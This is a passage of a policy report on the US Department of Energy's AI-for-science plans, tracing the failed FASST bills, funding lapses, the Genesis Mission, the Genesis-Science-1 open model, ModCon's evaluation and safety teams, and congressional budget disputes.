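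Fu gave the clearest account of how FASST's models would differ from commercial ones after Senator Angus King of Maine read out a poem about the committee that ChatGPT had written in three seconds. The poem included a senator from Texas, although the committee had none. Fu replied that commercial models learned from text across the internet, whereas FASST would train its models on scientific data of known origin so that they could follow the laws of mathematics, biology or physics.

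This worked better as an argument for scientific data than as a description of the plan, because Stevens's slides in May said the models would also learn from general text and code. Training on measurements also does not guarantee that a model will obey physical laws.

Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge said at the outset that he was not there to offer opinions on bills or policy (Gleason 2024, *Testimony of Dr. Shaun Gleason*). He asked for continued investment in AI that uses less energy, resists cyberattacks and protects private data. He also argued for a close partnership in which the laboratories would contribute data, facilities and scientific expertise, and industry would contribute its rapid development of hardware and software. When Murkowski asked about using public data to predict disasters, Gleason told her that people underestimate the work of organizing and labeling data for training,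 which he called the least exciting and most important part of FASST.

Gleason also said that Oak Ridge had worked with AMD and Microsoft on software that could train a trillion-parameter model on Frontier. This was the same kind of evidence as Aurora's early hardware tests. Neither Gleason nor Fu mentioned AuroraGPT in written testimony, though the project was by then six months old.

Manchin asked all three witnesses whether DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, were duplicating each other's work. They did not think so. Fu said that NSF trains people and gives grants to researchers across the country, while DOE builds large facilities and assembles big teams for particular problems. Gleason pointed out that Oak Ridge was already lending an older supercomputer, Summit, to an NSF-led project that gives researchers access to AI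 computing. The division between the two agencies is reasonable, but the committee spent little time on the harder question of whether DOE was duplicating the work of AI companies. It heard from no developer of frontier models, and none of the witnesses argued against DOE training its own.

The witnesses did acknowledge a staffing problem. Fu told Senator John Hoeven of North Dakota that companies paid "quite a lot more" than the laboratories, which competed by offering unusual facilities and a public mission. Gleason could not think of specific people who had left Oak Ridge for other countries, but said the laboratory lost many to American industry. FASST would have had to compete with the same companies for staff.

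### The November rewrite

Much of the hearing was about espionage. John Barrasso of Wyoming, the committee's senior Republican, accused DOE of failing to take Chinese intelligence seriously, and Manchin said he and Barrasso were working on stricter security rules for the laboratories. These concerns led to a new section on foreign visitors in the version of the U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) that Manchin reported to the full Senate on 21 November 2024.

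This version kept the FASST programme, its name and its four components. DOE would still have had to create at least eight centres, now including at least one for applied energy research, and to hire 500 researchers. The list of risks grew to nine entries, with additions for stolen or corrupted data and for any unforeseen risk that the secretary identified. But this version dropped the $2.4 billion a year, the centres' guaranteed $30 million and the tenth of the budget set aside for education.

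The only funding the bill still authorized was "such sums as may be necessary" through fiscal 2032 for its new section on visitors. Under that section, DOE's counterintelligence office would have had to assess the risks posed by visitors and temporary researchers from certain countries and advise the laboratories about them. According to the bill's findings, about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal 2023, more than 8,000 of them from China and Russia.

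Congress could still have appropriated money for FASST without the figure, but removing it made the bill a much weaker commitment. In July the committee's leading supporters of FASST had proposed a specific amount for the programme, but by November they were asking the Senate to approve its duties and settle the cost later.

### The House alternative

On 18 September 2024, Brandon Williams, a Republican from New York, and Suzanne Bonamici, a Democrat from Oregon, introduced a smaller bill in the House, H.R. 9671, the *Department of Energy Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. It would have authorized $300 million a year for six years, an eighth of the Senate's original annual figure, and rewritten DOE's existing AI research programme. It did not use the FASST name.

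| | Senate, July | House, September | Senate, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding for the AI programme | $2.4 billion a year for 5 years | $300 million a year for 6 years | No figure |
| Centres or institutes | At least 8 | At least 2 | At least 8 |
| Minimum funding per centre | $30 million a year | None | None |
| New researchers | At least 500 | No number | At least 500 |
| Risks the taxonomy must cover | 7 | None listed | 9 |

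The House bill also differed by letting universities, companies, nonprofit organizations and state agencies compete with the national laboratories for research funding. It still required DOE to develop "best-in-class" AI systems and make its supercomputers available for training them, but had no trillion-parameter definition of frontier AI and no three-year deadline. It also called for at least one test centre for energy-efficient AI hardware and algorithms.

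Williams and Bonamici's bill asked DOE for a risk taxonomy but did not specify what belonged in it. It supported research on the safety, security and control of AI systems, so DOE could have studied deception or unwanted autonomy, but the bill did not require it to. The strategic plan again had to be consistent with the 2023 laboratory report. The House bill's $300 million a year could have funded a substantial research programme, including work like AuroraGPT and EAIRA, but not the computing expansion in Stevens's sketch.

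On 1 October, SIIA praised the House science committee for sending DOE AI research legislation, presumably this bill, to the floor. Neither chamber's bill became law before that Congress ended on 3 January 2025, and bills do not carry over into a new Congress. *Department of Energy AI Act*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, lists S. 4664 as "now defunct". Manchin, the bill's chief sponsor, left the Senate when the Congress ended.

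### What happened to the money

In March 2024, before either bill existed, the Biden administration asked Congress for $455 million for AI at DOE in fiscal 2025, less than a fifth of what S. 4664 would later have allowed for a single year. The request covered DOE's AI work in general, so the figure is not an estimate of what FASST would cost.

Congress never passed a regular DOE budget for fiscal year 2025. Both chambers' appropriations committees drafted spending bills in the summer of 2024, but neither became law, and the committees' accompanying instructions to DOE also lapsed. Temporary measures funded the department until March 2025, when Congress passed a continuing resolution for the rest of the fiscal year. The resolution held the Office of Science at its 2024 total of about $8.2 billion and included no separate appropriation for FASST.

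Continuing resolutions generally keep agencies from starting programmes that had no funding the year before. DOE could still pay for AI research through its existing programmes, as it had for years, but could not begin a new $2.4 billion effort under a continuing resolution. Stevens's yearly targets began with fiscal 2026, which was due to start in October 2025. About six months before that date, FASST had neither authorization nor appropriation, and Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order.

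AuroraGPT depended less on FASST, because it relied on Argonne's internal funds and a supercomputer that DOE had already bought. It could continue without FASST, but only on a budget meant for a pilot.

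## The Genesis Mission and the money that followed

The FASST name fell out of use after Biden left office in January 2025. In a note on his website, Lockwood calls Genesis FASST's replacement, but no official document seems to make that connection or to name AuroraGPT as a forerunner. Genesis's aims overlap heavily with those of the earlier work, and some of the same people are involved. Stevens, for instance, now directs the consortium responsible for much of Genesis's work on models.

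President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* compares it to the Manhattan Project, as Stevens had compared his own proposal in 2023, and calls for a platform that would use federal data to train scientific foundation models. The platform would also support AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps towards a goal, such as running a simulation, checking the result and choosing the next simulation. Stevens's sketch of FASST included a similar role for a model that would propose hypotheses and coordinate the others, but Genesis gives agents as much prominence as the models.

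DOE aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within ten years. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, directs the mission. By June 2026 he was applying the goal to the country's whole "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026). It is unclear what would count as success. Zhang's *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (2025) reports that Gil told a House committee in December 2025 he would look at computing capacity, the size and readiness of datasets, the models' ability to solve problems, and whether scientists use them. Those measures could show that DOE had built a good platform, but not that American scientists were discovering twice as much.

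### The first money

The order gave DOE a list of tasks but could not supply new funding or legal authority (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025, *The Genesis Mission Executive Order*). Biden's 2023 order on AI had the same weakness.

Some money was already available through Public Law 119-21, the budget reconciliation act that Trump had signed on 4 July 2025. According to Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Re-Organization* (2025), Section 50404 provided $150 million for "Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models". Zhang describes this as money for DOE to work towards self-improving models, mainly by cleaning and preparing scientific data. The NNSA received another $115 million for AI. The two sums total $265 million, about a ninth of what the Senate's original FASST bill would have authorized for a single year.

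On 10 December 2025, DOE announced more than $320 million in awards. Argonne was to get $30 million to lead the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), and four laboratories would share $40 million for the American Science Cloud, a system for hosting models and data. The remaining $250 million or so would fund 14 robotics and automation projects and 37 awards for preparing data and developing models.

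The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025) attributes the funding to both the July act and "other DOE appropriations", but doesn't divide the awards between them. Unless DOE also drew on the NNSA's share, at least $170 million must have come from its other budgets. Some of the competitions had opened in 2024, before Genesis existed, so part of the announcement was older work that had been renamed.

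### Data and computing

Genesis is closest to FASST in its approach to data. ModCon's staff consider a dataset "AI-ready" if a programmer can load it straight into a model and it comes with a description of its contents. According to the Department of Energy's *What is ModCon?* (2026), by April 2026 they had linked eight catalogues holding petabytes of data and were building agents to convert raw measurements automatically. They measure their progress in catalogues and petabytes, which makes it hard to compare with FASST's goal of 1,000 trillion tokens.

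Preparing existing datasets is slow work. Gil said in November 2026 that it still required "a huge amount of effort" (Wilkinson 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Stevens had named data as FASST's most likely bottleneck two and a half years earlier.

DOE now relies more on partnerships with companies for computing. Slides from the Department of Energy (2026) list three partnership systems alongside the department's usual line of supercomputers: Lux, with AMD, and Equinox and Solstice, with Nvidia and Oracle. Equinox and Solstice are for Argonne. *Genesis Mission*, from the laboratory's computing facility (ALCF), describes both as in the early stages of development, so Aurora remains the facility's main contribution for now.

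Comparisons between the new machines and FASST's targets have to account for numerical precision. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed on many chips, so a system advertised at 1,000 exaflops with 4-bit numbers might reach only about 250 with the 16-bit numbers that Stevens used to rate Aurora. On paper, the 4-bit figure would meet FASST's target for 2030, while the 16-bit figure would fall between its targets for 2028 and 2029.

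### Genesis-Science-1

Genesis differs most from FASST in who trains the largest models. Stevens had argued that companies would not do the hard work for science. Under Genesis, DOE's model builders plan to work from "industry's advancements in AI", according to the department's *Models Team Fact Sheet*.

In July 2026, DOE and Arcee AI, an American developer of open models, announced Genesis-Science-1 (GS1). Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes it as a "trillion-parameter-class" language model with open weights, meaning anyone will be able to download its trained parameters and run it. Foster's 2024 plan for AuroraGPT also ended with a trillion-parameter model, but Argonne would have trained it itself.

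Arcee has secured the computers for GS1 and will train it, building on the next generation of its own Trinity models. The largest Trinity model so far has 400 billion parameters and uses only some of them for each token. If GS1 has the same design, it will need far fewer calculations than the six-calculations rule gives for a trillion parameters.

DOE's scientists will supply material, choose realistic tasks and judge the results. Much of the training will take place in "workbenches", the term used in Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research*. Each one recreates a piece of research, with its code, data, logs, half-finished results and failures. The model might have to modernize an old Fortran program, or work out why a simulation stopped and decide whether to restart it. To succeed, it must carry the job through to a report, change its approach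 when the evidence changes and leave a record that another researcher can check.

The workbenches reflect a different idea of scientific data from the one in Stevens's slides, where FASST's planners wanted to turn vast archives of measurements into tokens. GS1 will also use some scientific data in its early training, but the workbenches are meant to teach it how researchers work. Workbenches suit an agent better and need less data, though an expert has to spend time assembling each one.

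On 7 August DOE widened the effort into the Genesis Open Models Initiative, with GS1 as its first model. It invited companies, universities and research institutions to contribute open models, training data or help adapting the models to particular fields (Department of Energy, 2026). Argonne hosts the application website. DOE says reviewers check each proposal for scientific fit, rights to the material, available experts and tests, and technical compatibility before making a final selection.

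The first contributors of early-stage training data had to apply by 14 August and deliver by 28 August, and Arcee promised to release the model before the end of 2026. There was no sign of a release by early December. Because the timetable is so tight, the first round of outside data may have only a modest effect on GS1, though DOE expects to accept further contributions every three months.

GS1 could still help show how much DOE's own material improves a model, which AuroraGPT's training runs left open. Arcee would have to publish GS1's scores beside those of the Trinity model it is built on, ideally on tasks that neither saw in training, because a good score for GS1 alone would not separate DOE's contribution from Arcee's.

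### Why DOE wants open models

The main argument for open weights is control. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that a laboratory can run an open model on its own computers, keep the same version for years and retrain it for a specialized field, without depending on a company's online service. Open models thus meet one of the needs Stevens described in 2023, for powerful models inside secure facilities, without requiring DOE to train them.

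DOE is also working with Reflection AI, another American developer of open models. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) includes the claim that "you can't do scientific discovery on a closed model", which is wrong, since a Brookhaven physicist used one of OpenAI's closed models to derive a new equation in 2025. Open models are easier to inspect and reproduce, which is reason enough for a laboratory to want them.

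### Evaluation and safety

ModCon has separate teams for evaluation and safety, which gives both subjects a firmer place than they had in Stevens's yearly targets for FASST. The evaluation team is developing tests of whether models are robust, reproducible and scientifically valid. A public leaderboard will compare the models on tasks the laboratories consider important.

The safety team is building agents to examine other teams' models. One agent compiles a dossier on a model from its code, design and outputs. Other agents then estimate how uncertain the model's answers are, look for ways to attack or defend it, and try to explain its behaviour. Researchers can run these checks on a laptop or each time they change their code. Five of the model teams that answered a ModCon survey listed adversarial evaluation among their main research needs.

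These tools mainly test whether a scientific model is reliable and secure. The Senate's FASST bill would also have required DOE to study dangerous abilities, including deception and help with weapons. This testing matters more for an open model because its developers cannot withdraw it once people have copied the weights.

The safeguards for GS1 cover its use by the laboratories. The model will run approved tools in isolated environments, without blanket access to DOE's systems, and people will approve decisions about safety, security and publication. Arcee AI acknowledges that each institution must design and enforce its own controls, but someone who downloads GS1 for a harmful purpose will have no reason to do so. DOE reviews the material it contributes before release, which should keep classified data out of the model, but a model may still learn dangerous chemistry from public sources.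 Arcee's plan includes evaluation before release, but the standards it describes concern scientific soundness and reproducibility.

### From DOE's problems to the government's

FASST's applications would have served DOE's own fields. Genesis began with a similar focus, as the executive order required at least 20 challenges in areas such as nuclear energy, critical materials, semiconductors and quantum science. In July 2026 the White House extended the mission to more than 15 agencies and a new list of challenges. According to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), the Department of Veterans Affairs will use health records, genomic data and DOE's computers to detect disease earlier, and NASA will use AI to search more than 150 petabytes of space data. The NNSA will use agents to design and test weapon components faster.

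The $5 billion in the announcement's title is a total of federal commitments. Agencies are contributing datasets and research facilities as well as awards and funding opportunities, so the figure does not mean Congress had provided $5 billion for Genesis.

DOE also selected 278 projects that month from a $293 million competition. If those projects received the whole sum, they would average just over $1 million each. The Senate's original bill would have guaranteed each of FASST's centres at least $30 million a year, enough to keep a large group together. DOE has spread this part of the Genesis money much more thinly, so it can try many ideas, but any one team will find it harder to train a large model.

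Climate research has a less certain place under the Genesis Mission than under FASST, whose planners counted climate records among their training data. The Trump administration requested no money for DOE's research on earth system modelling in fiscal 2026, but DOE still lists the field among the uses it hopes to find for the Genesis open models.

### Argonne's people

Much of AuroraGPT's leadership also appears among ModCon's staff. Foreman listed AuroraGPT's planning group in December 2025, and the Department of Energy named ModCon's staff four months later.

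| Researcher | Part in AuroraGPT | Part in ModCon |
|---|---|---|
| Rick Stevens | Principal investigator | Director |
| Ian Foster | Co-investigator | Leads work on a common framework for agents |
| Franck Cappello | EAIRA evaluation method | Co-leads work on best practices |
| Sandeep Madireddy | EAIRA evaluation method | Leads work on models that combine text with other data |
| Rinku Gupta | Planning group | Helps lead work on best practices |
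| Fangfang Xia | Planning group | Works on models that combine text with other data |
| Rajeev Thakur | Presented the project in 2024 and 2025 | Works on data standards |

ModCon differs from AuroraGPT in more than its larger budget. All 17 laboratories take part, and researchers from other laboratories lead the evaluation and safety teams. Foster's team and the Aurora computer carried over from AuroraGPT, but the AuroraGPT models have no obvious role. When the team demonstrated its agent framework by processing 1.4 billion tokens in 35 minutes on 2,048 of Aurora's nodes, it used Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3.

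Argonne's inference service also carried over to Genesis. ALCF presents it as a resource for the mission and as part of the American Science Cloud. Because the service runs other developers' models as well as Argonne's own, Genesis could use it whether or not AuroraGPT's training went well.

### What the companies offered

On 8 October 2026 the White House announced that 11 companies had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to the Genesis Mission Consortium, DOE's forum for working with outside organizations. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The other eight, including Anthropic and Google, pledged the remaining $700 million. By late November the companies' commitments to the mission as a whole had reached $2.5 billion.

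The October figure of $2.4 billion happens to match the yearly sum in the Senate's original FASST bill. If Congress had appropriated the bill's money, DOE could have spent it each year on salaries, data preparation and its own computers. The companies instead made a single set of pledges, mostly for the use of their own products. Providing those products may cost them much less than $2.4 billion, depending on how they priced them.

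The pledges are still valuable because they give scientists access to stronger models than the laboratories have trained, and EAIRA's sessions had shown plenty of demand for such models. But computing credits cannot be used to pay physicists to sort old measurements. The companies also stand to benefit, because researchers who build their work around one supplier's tools may keep paying for them after the credits run out.

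### Congress and the next budget

Gil told Axios in June 2026 that for Genesis to last, Congress needed to provide more money for research and pass a bipartisan law making the mission permanent (Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026)). FASST had failed to get either. Section 50404 gives some of the work a basis in law, but Congress passed it before Genesis existed, and it covers much less than the mission now does. The rest depends heavily on an executive order, which a later president could revoke as Trump revoked Biden's.

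For fiscal 2027 the White House asked for $1.2 billion for DOE's AI and quantum office. Both chambers rejected the request. In November a Senate committee's draft would have capped Genesis-related work across three DOE offices at about $467.8 million, Wilkinson reported. That is less than a fifth of the annual sum in the original FASST bill, though much more than the July 2025 act provided. In early December 2026 Congress had not passed the budget, and DOE was operating at fiscal 2026 levels under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December.

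### The dispute over research funds

In a November 2026 interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

The December 2025 awards show why the dispute is hard to settle. DOE used ordinary appropriations for projects it announced under the Genesis name. But where it had opened the competition in 2024, the money was probably going to AI research anyway, and only the label changed. Diversion in the stronger sense would mean that Genesis took money other researchers would otherwise have received. Establishing that would require comparing each research programme's planned budget with what it got.

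For fiscal 2026, the administration proposed cutting the Office of Science by 14 per cent, to $7.1 billion, and biological and environmental research by more than half, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2025). The administration wanted to cut DOE's total budget by 7 per cent, while the House bill would have cut it by 3 per cent and the Senate bill by 1 per cent.

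Asad Ramzanali, chief of staff of the White House science office under Biden, argues that Genesis should be part of a broad federal research effort and not a substitute for other agencies' work, as reported in Tech Policy Press' *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. His objection is sound even if Gil is right about the diverted funds, because Genesis's models will need new measurements to learn from and experiments to test their predictions, and both depend on the research the administration proposed to cut.
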